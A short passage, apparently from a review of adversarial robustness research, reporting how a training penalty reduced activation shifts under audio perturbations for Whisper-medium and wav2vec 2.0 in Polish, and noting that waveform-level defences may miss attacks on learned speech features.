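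Nafez and colleagues also estimated how far the perturbations moved the activations. In Polish, the penalty reduced this distance by about 42% for Whisper-medium and 68% for wav2vec 2.0. The distance comes closer to measuring features than an error rate does, and the reduction suggests that the encoder itself changed. However, they estimated it only for the perturbations they generated, which may not include the worst ones within the budget.

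All of these tests limit or measure changes to the waveform or its spectrogram. Defences built for waveform noise may miss attacks that act on learned speech features, such as those researchers reported in June 2026.
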